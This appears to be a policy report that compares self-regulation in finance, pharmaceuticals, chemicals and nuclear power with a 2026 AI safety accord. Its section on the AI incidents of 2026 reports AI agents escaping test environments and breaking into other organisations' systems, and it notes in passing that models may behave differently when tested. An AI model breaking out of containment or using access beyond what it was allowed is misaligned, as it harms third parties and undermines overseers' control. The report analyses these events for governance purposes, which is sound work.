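If the bank owes three months' interest at LIBOR on contracts worth $50 billion, it saves

$50 billion × 0.0001 × ¼ = $1.25 million.

Traders at Barclays and other banks simply asked the colleagues who submitted the rates for a higher or lower number.

The financial crisis created another conflict. The association published each bank's answer, so the market took a high answer as a sign that other banks considered that bank a risky borrower. Barclays lowered its answers to look healthier. Publication thus gave banks another reason to cheat, although it should have discouraged cheating.

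The association was badly placed to stop this. Its LIBOR committee drew heavily on the banks that submitted the rates, and it could remove a bank from the panel but not fine it. Journalists questioned the figures in the spring of 2008, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent British officials suggestions for reform that June, but the association made only limited changes.

In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million, and its chief executive resigned within a week. Penalties for all the banks involved eventually reached about $9 billion. The British government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior financial regulator, to review the system, and he recommended taking it away from the association. Parliament then made running LIBOR and submitting rates to it regulated activities, and made it a crime to mislead others deliberately in order to influence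 the benchmark. The new Financial Conduct Authority began supervising LIBOR in April 2013, and a subsidiary of the exchange company ICE took over running it in early 2014.

The statute removed the association's conflict of interest but didn't make the estimates easier to check, because banks had largely stopped lending to one another in this way. One of the rates had only 15 suitable loans in all of 2016. Regulators moved the markets to rates based on real overnight transactions, and banks submitted their last dollar LIBOR estimates in June 2023.

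Courts also had trouble judging the estimates. In 2022 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors hadn't proved that the bank's estimates were false. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known LIBOR trader, because the judge should have let the jury decide whether the estimates were genuine.

### How AI compares

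The September 2026 accord resembles the investment banks' programme and early LIBOR more than it resembles FINRA:

| | FINRA | Investment banks' programme | LIBOR before 2013 | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms take part? | Yes, to do business with the public | No | No | No |
| Public supervisor | The SEC, under a statute | The SEC, without clear power over parent companies | None for the benchmark itself | A government task force, without a statute |
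| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the industry | Loss of the capital exemption | Removal from the panel | None stated |
| What outsiders can measure | Trades, fees and customers' accounts | Capital ratios, partly based on the banks' own models | Estimates of loans that might never happen | Whether audits and committees exist, but not how safe a model is |

**Compulsory membership.** FINRA's power to expel matters because a broker can't stay in business without membership. An AI company could leave the accord and keep selling the same models. Congress could change this by requiring developers to belong to a self-regulatory body before they release frontier models in the United States. Amazon and Microsoft would then have to join, though the rule would be hard to apply to a foreign developer that lets anyone download its model. The body would also have only a handful of members, so a firm's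 direct rivals would probably dominate decisions about that firm. FINRA can avoid this because it has more than 3,000 members.

The Alpine rulings suggest that a private AI body with power to block a release would need a government agency able to overrule it, perhaps before the block took effect. No such agency exists yet. The government's testing center has no statutory basis, and its budget of up to $10 million for 2026 is less than a hundredth of FINRA's revenue. A compulsory fee on developers could fund a much larger body without letting any company choose its own examiner. But the SEC's pace would be too slow for AI, where a model may be obsolete within a year. Review would need a short deadline, and the law would have to specify whether the company could release its model if the agency missed the deadline.

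**The power to expel.** In 2025, 163 firms left FINRA for various reasons, and investors could take their business to thousands of others. Expelling one of five or six leading AI developers would disrupt millions of customers, so officials might never do it, and the company would know that. FINRA's practice of barring individuals may be a better model. Banning the executive who approved a dangerous release would leave the product available to customers while giving managers a strong personal reason to follow the rules.

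**Measurable conduct.** FINRA could count 35,000 violations by Alpine because each involved a charge to a customer. An AI regulator could also check some things, such as whether a company ran a test before release, gave an evaluator access or reported an incident on time. A company's judgement that its model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon is much more like a LIBOR submission, since it is an estimate of something that may never happen, made by people whose employer profits from a particular answer. Regulators eventually replaced LIBOR with rates based on real loans, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Like Bear Stearns, a developer could pass every check an auditor knows how to make and still be unsafe.

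## Self-regulation in pharmaceuticals

The pharmaceutical industry regulates itself mainly on how it markets drugs and whether it discloses payments to doctors. The testing of drugs before they are sold, which people often have in mind when they compare AI with medicines, is governed by law. In the United States, Britain and the European Union, companies cannot legally sell a new medicine until a public regulator has examined the evidence and approved it.

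The September 2026 accord is therefore a voluntary arrangement for a job that the state does under drug law. This means pharmaceuticals can't serve as an example of an industry that safely decides for itself what to release. The marketing codes are still a useful comparison because they have run for decades and their cases are published, so researchers can count the breaches.

The state keeps a role even in marketing. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) explains that British and Swedish regulators have a statutory duty to control drug promotion and have delegated much of it to trade associations. This is co-regulation, like FINRA's system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates promotion directly.

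### How the British code works

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the companies' trade body, introduced its code in 1958. In 1993 it set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) to enforce the code. Under the code, companies must make accurate and balanced claims, must not advertise prescription drugs to the public, and may offer doctors only limited hospitality.

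Suppose a doctor sees an advertisement that plays down a drug's side effects. According to PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025* and its page on *Sanctions*, the case would go like this:

1. The doctor complains, free of charge. A rival company can complain too, but must first try to settle the matter with the advertiser.
2. A case preparation manager asks the company for a response and decides whether there is a case to answer. The manager then takes no part in the ruling.
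3. At least two members of the PMCPA's panel decide whether the doctor has proved the complaint on the balance of probabilities.
4. Either side can appeal to a board with an independent, legally qualified chair, eight independent members and eight from the industry. The independent members always outnumber the industry's at a hearing.
5. A company in breach promises in writing to stop. It pays £5,000 for each matter it lost, or £13,000 if it appealed and lost again.
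6. The PMCPA publishes a report on the case. If the company broke Clause 2, which covers conduct that discredits the industry, the PMCPA also advertises the breach in the medical press.
7. For grave or repeated breaches, the appeal board can order an audit or issue a public reprimand. It can also report the company to the ABPI's own board, which can suspend or expel it.

A company that lost on three matters would pay £15,000, or £39,000 after a failed appeal. PMCPA's *Administrative charges* states that these charges "are not fines", because they are meant to fund the handling of complaints. They brought in £1.64 million in 2025, over half of the PMCPA's income. Nobody pays when a doctor's complaint fails, so the PMCPA has a slight financial reason to find breaches. That reason is weakened by a levy on ABPI members, which rises or falls to cover the PMCPA's costs.

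If a company refuses to accept the PMCPA's authority, complaints about it go to the state regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A company that refuses to sign the AI accord faces no similar referral.

The system is slow. Complaints from 2024 led to 119 cases, and in 69 of them (58%) the company had broken the code. These cases took an average of 52 weeks, by which time many advertising campaigns would have ended. The PMCPA hired more staff and cut its backlog from 155 cases to 81 during 2025, so it may get faster.

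### Counting the breaches

Zetterqvist and colleagues studied the rules of the British and Swedish self-regulation systems and collected complaints and rulings from 2004 to 2012. Two of the researchers independently retrieved and coded the figures. The team compared the charges companies paid with estimated drug sales.

| | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases in breach | 597 (64% of complaints) | 536 (59%) |
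| Breaches treated as particularly serious | 100 cases | 101 cases |
| Cases that began with the body's own monitoring | 2 | 430 |
| Average charges per year, 2009–2012 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

British companies paid about half a cent for every €100 of sales and Swedish ones about 1.4 cents. American brokers pay FINRA roughly one cent per $100 of revenue. By contrast, the US Department of Justice recovered nearly $10.5 billion from drug companies in whistleblower cases between January 2009 and September 2012. That was 80 cents for every $100 of American prescription drug sales, more than 150 times the British share. American companies had broken the rules despite the risk of such penalties, and some critics think even these sums are too low to deter them.

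The Swedish and British systems are both supposed to monitor advertising as well as respond to complaints, but monitoring led to far more cases in Sweden. Swedish companies must submit copies of much of their promotional material, and checking it produced nearly half of all complaints, including 44 of the serious cases. The British authority opened only two cases through monitoring in nine years.

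Britain was better at getting people to complain. Health professionals made 370 complaints there, compared with 68 in Sweden. Companies' current or former employees made 45, compared with none in Sweden. One possible reason is that Britain keeps complainants' names confidential. None of Sweden's serious cases involved gifts or hospitality, which an inspector is unlikely to discover by reading advertisements. A good system would probably need both complaints and inspections.

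Zetterqvist and colleagues conclude that the systems fail to deter offenders, because each country had more than one breach a week. The repeat offenders are the best evidence for this conclusion, since the breach rate alone could also mean that the systems are good at catching offenders. Seven large companies each committed more than ten serious breaches, and Bayer kept making a claim about its erectile dysfunction drug Levitra in Sweden despite three successive rulings against it. But the study doesn't compare these countries with a similar one where the state enforces the same rules, so it can't show that a public regulator would have done better. It also doesn't count breaches that nobody reported.

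Mulinari, Pashley and Ozieranski (2025) extended the British data to 1,776 complaints from 2004 to 2021. According to a summary by the University of Bath, 159 companies broke the code, and 20 of them did so in at least half of the 18 years. Rulings under Clause 2 averaged about 11 a year until 2018, then jumped to 25, 30 and 23 in the next three years. According to the PMCPA's figures, they then fell to 16 or 17 for each year's complaints from 2022 to 2024. It's hard to tell whether behaviour worsened and then improved, because the number of rulings also depends on how many people complain and how strictly the panel judges their complaints.

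### The suspension of Novo Nordisk

In June 2021, someone who claimed to be a British health professional sent the PMCPA a screenshot of a LinkedIn post for a free course on weight management. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Saxenda, had agreed to pay for up to 13,000 people to take the course. It also paid for a document, which normally cost £79, that let pharmacists and others who finished the course supply Saxenda without individual prescriptions.

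Novo Nordisk denied every breach. It called the complaint malicious and defamatory and argued that an independent training firm had written the course, according to PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3525/6/21*. But the course described Saxenda in detail and barely covered the alternatives, and one slide dealt with "Pricing and Potential Profit". The company accepted two of the panel's rulings and appealed the others. It lost the appeal in September 2022, after admitting that the course would not have met the code if the company had made it.

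The appeal board reported the company to the board of the ABPI, whose president, Pinder Sahota, also headed Novo Nordisk in Britain. He resigned as president during the process, according to Pink Sheet's *ABPI President Steps Down Amid Novo Nordisk Code Of Practice Breach*. In October a majority of the ABPI board members present wanted to suspend the company at once, but the ABPI's rules required 75%. The board ordered an audit instead and was not reassured by the result. In March 2023, almost 21 months after the complaint, it voted unanimously to suspend the company for two years and require two more audits and advance checks on its promotional material.

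Novo Nordisk was only the eighth company the ABPI had suspended in 40 years, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk returns to ABPI fold after two-year suspension*. A year into the suspension, the board still doubted that the company was taking the matter seriously enough. In July 2024 the appeal board reprimanded it again, this time for failing to disclose about £7.8 million in payments to more than 150 organisations, most of them in healthcare (PMCPA's *Public reprimand for Novo Nordisk*, 2024). The company had found and reported these omissions itself. In March 2025 the ABPI's board decided that the company had reformed and readmitted it without conditions.

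Novo Nordisk lost its ABPI membership through the suspension but kept its customers, since a company doesn't have to belong to the ABPI to sell medicines in Britain. It launched Wegovy, its successor to Saxenda, there in September 2023. But the company also went through two years of audits and rewrote its procedures, which suggests that it cared about its standing with doctors and other companies.

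Its rivals had a reason to be strict. The ABPI's board wanted to protect both patients and the industry's "privileged position of being permitted to self-regulate". In other words, they feared that one company's conduct could bring a harsher system on all of them. AI companies have less to fear while the president opposes legislation. An association of AI developers could suspend a member more easily than it could ban the member's models, because customers would lose nothing by the suspension, but for the same reason the member might not care. The ABPI's public case report gives the board's opinion of each audit but not the audit itself, so outsiders have to trust the board's judgment that the company has changed.

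### Payments to doctors

Drug companies pay doctors to give talks, advise on products and attend conferences. Since 2015 the industry's rules have required British companies to disclose such payments, which appear in a public database called Disclosure UK. The total for 2025, including payments to organisations such as hospitals, was £929.6 million, according to the ABPI.

For years many companies named a doctor only if the doctor agreed. Payments to anyone who refused went into an anonymous total. A patient who looked up a doctor and found nothing couldn't tell whether the doctor had taken no money or had refused to be named. Figures from the ABPI show how the gap has shrunk:

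| Year of payment | Estimated share of paid health professionals whose names were public |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 78.8% |
| 2023 | 80.8% |
| 2024 | 91.9% |

By value, 98.5% of payments outside research and development now have a named recipient, partly because more than 50 companies changed their legal grounds for publishing the data from consent to "legitimate interests", which doesn't require the doctor's permission. The industry managed this without a new law, but it took about ten years. The percentages also leave out payments that a company fails to report. Novo Nordisk's missing £7.8 million was between 10% and 14% of its total for each of the years concerned.

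In the United States, federal law has required disclosure of payments to doctors since 2013. Companies report the payments to the government, which publishes them in a database called Open Payments and can fine companies for leaving any out. Doctors can dispute an entry but can't withhold consent, so the database is designed to name every doctor whom companies report. It may still be incomplete, because companies can break the law. *Comparing pharmaceutical company payments in the four UK countries* notes that neither the American government nor the industry there regulates the disclosure of payments to patient groups, while Europe's trade association has required it since 2012.

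Most European countries rely on the pharmaceutical industry to regulate its own disclosure of payments to healthcare professionals. *Accessibility and quality of drug company disclosures of payments to healthcare professionals* covers 37 countries, at least 22 of which have self-regulation alone. *International comparison of pharmaceutical industry payment disclosures in the UK and Japan* found little support for the claimed strengths of self-regulation and judged it inferior to public regulation. The paper recommends regular independent audits because the present systems mostly rely on complaints.

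Disclosure doesn't reliably change what doctors do. Some American states had disclosure laws before the federal one. Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair (2012) found that the laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect on prescribing. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) found that doctors in Massachusetts prescribed fewer branded drugs after that state's law. Massachusetts published its data in a searchable form, which may explain the difference.

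Disclosure may even reduce trust. In *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (2019), Kanter and colleagues found that national disclosure was associated with lower trust in people's own doctors, whether or not those doctors had taken any money. If AI audits became public, careful developers might similarly lose some trust because of what auditors found at careless ones. This would give companies a motive to keep audits secret, although it would be a poor reason to do so.

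The British industry hopes that its code will improve its reputation. In a 2024 YouGov survey, 53% of Britons considered drug companies at least somewhat trustworthy, which put the industry third out of 12, according to Undark's *Should the Pharmaceutical Industry Police Itself?* (2024). The code may have contributed little to this trust, because most patients have probably never heard of it, but they know that a public regulator has approved their medicines.

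### The fees that fund the FDA

Drug companies also pay for part of their own public regulation. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which Congress first passed in 1992, a company that asks the FDA to approve a new drug pays a fee, now more than $4 million for an application that includes clinical data. The company pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and the fees fund reviewers and other costs of the approval process.

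In return, the FDA accepts performance goals. The best known is to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review, and 90% of priority applications within six. The agency and the industry renegotiate the goals every five years. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* describes more than a year of talks on the next agreement, which covers 2028 to 2032. The FDA published the draft in August 2026 and must send a final version to Congress by January 15, 2027. Congress then has to pass a law before the current one expires in September 2027.

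The arrangement is a partnership in that both sides benefit. Companies get faster and more predictable decisions, and the FDA gets staff that Congress might not have funded. Critics see a risk of capture because the FDA depends on money from the companies it regulates and has to agree on its working methods with them.

The negotiations give this criticism some support. Patient and consumer groups have their own meetings with the FDA but don't take part in its talks with industry. Their seventh meeting, in May 2026, lasted half an hour, and FDA staff confirmed there that the industry talks were over, according to FDA minutes (2026). The industry also has bargaining power over fees. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that a proposed $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug on people abroad became a $2 million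 discount for those that do so in the United States. This concession isn't evidence that the FDA approves drugs it should reject.

Evidence on approvals is mixed. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data, and the estimates shrank after corrections. If the effect is real, the deadlines are more to blame than the fees, and Congress could still impose deadlines if it funded the agency from taxes. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster approval under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Faster approval can therefore be worth some mistakes when a delay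 keeps sick people from a treatment. That case is harder to make for most AI releases, because an older model that does nearly the same job is usually available.

Several features limit the companies' influence. A company can't take its application to a more lenient regulator, and Congress has the final say on the agreement. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a set level, which the American Action Forum calls a key guardrail because it prevents fees from replacing public money. The US testing center for AI receives no such fees, and its 2026 budget roughly equals what the FDA collects for two drug applications.

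If Congress charged AI developers a similar fee, it could set the review deadlines itself instead of leaving them to negotiation, and it could let testers extend a deadline when they find something alarming.

### What AI could borrow from the marketing codes

The accord leaves out some British and Swedish methods that would be easy to copy. AI developers could send every safety test report to a common body, as Swedish companies do with their advertisements, so that the body wouldn't have to wait for a complaint. It could also publish a reasoned report on each case, including those in which the company had done nothing wrong.

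Complaints would work less well in AI, because hardly anyone outside a company can see that it skipped a test, whereas doctors and rival companies can spot a misleading drug advertisement. Nearly all useful complaints would have to come from employees. Even in Britain, where complainants can stay anonymous, only two of the 100 complaints from 2025 that went forward came from current or former staff and contractors. An AI scheme would need much better protection for whistleblowers, or inspectors with permanent access.

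### No clinical trial for AI

Drug regulators can also rely on randomized trials, a method that AI regulators lack. In a typical trial of a blood pressure drug, researchers decide beforehand which results will count, then randomly give some patients the drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment. People may still argue about whether the benefits are worth the side effects, but they mostly agree on how to measure both.

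A trial is good at finding common harms to the people who take a drug. If n patients take it and none has a particular reaction, then with 95% confidence

true rate of the reaction < about 3 ÷ n.

A trial in which 3,000 people took the drug with no cases of liver failure would rule out a rate above roughly 1 in 1,000. Regulators can accept that limit and keep watching for rarer problems after approval. A similar trial of an AI model would need about 30 million users to rule out a rate above 1 in 10 million for users who would cause a catastrophe with it. A bad result in that trial would be the catastrophe itself, and most of the victims would never have agreed to take part.

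AI testers therefore measure substitutes, such as whether a model can answer expert questions about pathogens. In the closest equivalent to a drug trial, researchers give a random half of the volunteers access to a model, then compare how well both halves do on a harmless laboratory task. This can show whether the model helps, but not how many people would misuse it. Such trials are also too slow to keep up with new models, and a model, unlike a pill, may behave differently when tested.

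An AI agency modelled on the FDA, which some Americans favour, would start without the FDA's most persuasive kind of evidence, the controlled trial. Companies could dispute a refusal, and critics an approval, by arguing that the test didn't measure real danger. The FDA also started without this evidence. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, Congress required companies to show the agency that new drugs were safe, but it didn't require well-controlled studies showing that they worked until 1962. The agency reviewed drugs under the weaker standard for those 24 years, while scientists were still developing the modern trial.

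## Self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

British drug companies suspended Novo Nordisk partly because they feared that its conduct would bring stricter rules on all of them. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear utilities have even more reason to fear this, because an accident at one plant can kill thousands of people and frighten the neighbours of every other plant. Each industry responded to a disaster by agreeing to regulate itself. The nuclear scheme has a good reputation among officials, but companies that joined the chemical scheme seem to have polluted at least as much as similar companies that stayed out.

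### How one company's accident hurts the others

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) compares an industry's reputation to a fishery. A company that has an accident reduces the goodwill its rivals also depend on, much as a boat that takes too many fish leaves fewer for everyone. This happens when outsiders can't tell companies apart, or find it easier to treat them all alike. For example, the US government couldn't establish which companies had filled certain toxic waste dumps, so it charged every chemical producer a fee for the clean-up.

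Barnett and King tested the idea on 735 companies with chemical operations. They found 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, and measured how far other companies' share prices had moved from their expected level five days later. Early in the period, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. After Bhopal, the average loss from an accident rose to about 1.1%. It became negligible once the industry had set up a self-regulation programme.

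A loss of 1.1% is enough to give companies a reason to police one another. Suppose 11 companies are each worth $10 billion. An accident at one of them costs the other ten a total of $1.1 billion. Barnett and King found that companies that had accidents lost an average of 1.4%, which would be $140 million for the company responsible. If preventing the accident would cost $300 million, that company would lose money by preventing it, but the other ten would gain a lot by forcing it to. Each of the ten would also prefer to leave the enforcement to the other nine.

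Share prices reflect what investors feared, which isn't quite the same as what the public believed. Accidents also explained only a tiny part of the movement in prices. Barnett and King looked for evidence that memories of Bhopal had faded and found none, but another change around 1990 might have contributed.

### Responsible Care

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to take part.

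The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning, but they did not set targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

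Companies had to open up to their neighbours, so they gave thousands of plant tours and worked with local officials on emergency plans. Barnett and King think this openness explains why investors stopped punishing the whole industry for each accident. Residents who already know what a plant does and what could go wrong there learn less from a small leak.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used a public database in which plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. They compared each plant's releases with the amount expected from a plant of its size that made the same kind of product.

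Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join Responsible Care. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. When King and Lenox compared each company's performance before and after it joined or left, they found no significant effect. They concluded that the programme had probably not helped, but were cautious about saying it had done harm. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier.

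Companies that expect trouble in cutting pollution may join Responsible Care to get help, and their pollution records would then look bad even if the programme worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method relies on companies joining with all their plants at once. For example, if local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less, so it may join. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing many such plants with similar non-members gives a fairer test of whether the programme reduces pollution.

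On this test, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it easier to clean up another. If it does, the estimate probably understates how much membership raised pollution.

The results for accidents were much more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a cut of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

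Companies may have worked harder to prevent accidents because people are more likely to notice an explosion than a slow rise in emissions. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see a problem without solving it. An AI scheme might likewise do more about failures that reach the news than about dangers that only careful testing would reveal.

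### Hiding among the members

A scheme that admits everyone makes its members look alike, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Without a common code, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A careless company that joins the scheme can also cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it followed normal practice. Careless companies therefore have more to gain from joining than careful ones, and less reason to improve once they are members.

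According to Barnett and King, membership is a useful sign of quality only under fairly strict conditions. Joining must not be worthwhile for a bad company, somebody independent must check compliance, and outsiders must be able to reward members or punish non-members. Responsible Care at first met none of these conditions very well. Barnett and King found that members' shares were no better protected from other companies' accidents than non-members' shares. Companies apparently joined anyway to keep the programme going, because it helped the whole industry. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) gives evidence for this explanation from ten years of data.

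In 2005, the chemical industry began requiring members of its voluntary program to have an outside body certify that they complied. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members among 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

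A likely reason for these results is that certifiers checked companies against codes that still let each company choose its own targets. An auditor can confirm that a company has a programme to reduce waste even if the programme achieves little. The September 2026 accord has the same weakness, because none of its four layers specifies how safe a model must be.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

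In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman said the utilities had realised that an event at any plant would affect all the others, and that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO.

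INPO inspects plants instead of relying on companies to assess themselves. In 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. It now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, as Gallier (2026) reports in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. The inspectors therefore include people who have run reactors and can recognize poor operation.

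INPO grades each plant, and its leaders present the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face peers who know that an accident there could ruin their own businesses. The insurer that the utilities jointly own also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. Federal rules require nuclear plants to carry insurance, so a utility can't avoid a higher premium by going without.

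The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can shut a plant down, but INPO seldom needs to involve it. King and Lenox, who quote a description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", report that INPO had shown the agency its assessment of a plant only twice, and that in one case the agency inspected the plant itself and then ordered a shutdown.

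Peer pressure could still be slow, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, executives' fear of embarrassment was not enough until the regulator acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years before the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and closed the plant in 1987. INPO then told the utility's board that management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left.

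### How much credit INPO deserves

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), the best-known study of INPO, describes an extraordinary transformation in safety after Three Mile Island and credits much of it to self-regulation. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. This measures reliability more than safety, but plants that rarely break down are usually well run. Over the same period, unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from around seven a year to fewer than one.

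It is unclear how much INPO itself contributed to these improvements, because all the utilities joined, leaving no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. Responsible Care may look worse than INPO partly because researchers could test its effect by comparing members with non-members.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin layer of metal. Lochbaum (2017) writes that if that layer had broken, the accident could have been worse than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly delayed cleaning and inspections because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped them.

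INPO may have weakened public regulation too. According to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the industry resisted government inspections of how managers ran their plants, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO on plant management. Critics fear that AI pledges will displace regulation in a similar way, although in the nuclear case officials, rather than voters, became less willing to press for it.

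### Reports that the public can't read

INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that staff will admit mistakes and inspectors will be blunt. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for safety reports INPO had given it. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally release them to the public. AI companies could make a similar argument about test results they choose to share with the government.

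INPO's standing therefore depends on a small group of executives, insurers and officials. Claims Journal (2010) called it a "little-known" watchdog three decades after its founding, so most people who accept nuclear power are unlikely to do so because they trust INPO. They can, however, read the inspection reports that the NRC publishes. The AI accord relies on private audits, with no comparable public reports.

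### The AI incidents of 2026

Bhopal changed how outsiders saw the whole chemical industry, and Three Mile Island changed how they saw nuclear power. In the summer of 2026, three AI developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests.

In the first case, an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13, and that OpenAI detected it only after it had ended and the FBI already knew. On July 30, Anthropic announced that a review of more than 141,000 test runs had found three organisations whose systems its Claude models had entered. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed. Meta disclosed an incident on August 5, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, as Muncaster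 (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

Meta's incident and Anthropic's first three involved the same outside testing company, Irregular. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same" test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Meta and Anthropic thus shared a source of accidents as well as a reputation, and hiring an independent evaluator had not prevented the problem.

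The incidents did act as a shared shock, at least among people in the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development (The Straits Times, *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman didn't sign but said that developers might have to slow down. The accord, with its promise on hacking, followed in late September.

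Outsiders' reactions are harder to interpret. The White House called in all the leading developers in August, but only to discuss a testing framework that the president had ordered in June, before any of the disclosures. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked only OpenAI to preserve its documents. Large majorities of Americans already wanted binding safety rules in June, so later polls can't show how much the incidents added to that support. The shock was also much smaller than Bhopal. Nobody is known to have died, and no company lost permission to operate.

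### Could AI companies police one another?

The public has trouble telling AI developers apart, since most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic or xAI. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that they appear in industries that people consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. AI seems to fit that description. But some companies depend more than others on their industry's reputation. King and Lenox found that companies focused on chemicals were more likely to join Responsible Care than companies with many other businesses. Amazon and Microsoft, which have many other businesses, stayed out of the AI accord, but Google and Meta, which also do, signed it.

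Punishing a careless member would be much harder for an AI industry group than in nuclear power, because a reactor needs a licence and insurance, while an AI developer generally needs neither to release a model. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations a possible model for oil companies, but insisted that self-policing could only supplement government oversight. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, which draws on nuclear power and aviation, is more optimistic about AI industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, arguing that they can use developers' expertise to reduce risks without placing excessive burdens on companies. The argument about expertise is sound, but the nuclear industry's experts had the backing of a regulator.

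Competition would also make INPO's model harder for AI companies to copy. When utilities founded INPO, most had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer from one company could inspect another's reactor without either company losing customers. Oil & Gas Journal warned that oil companies copying INPO would face worries about competition law and trade secrets that regulated utilities largely avoided. The same worries would be serious for AI companies. Anthropic would be reluctant to let OpenAI's engineers into its laboratories, and an agreement among rivals to delay one company's model could look like illegal collusion. Permanent inspectors who work for no developer would reduce both problems, but they would be harder to recruit.

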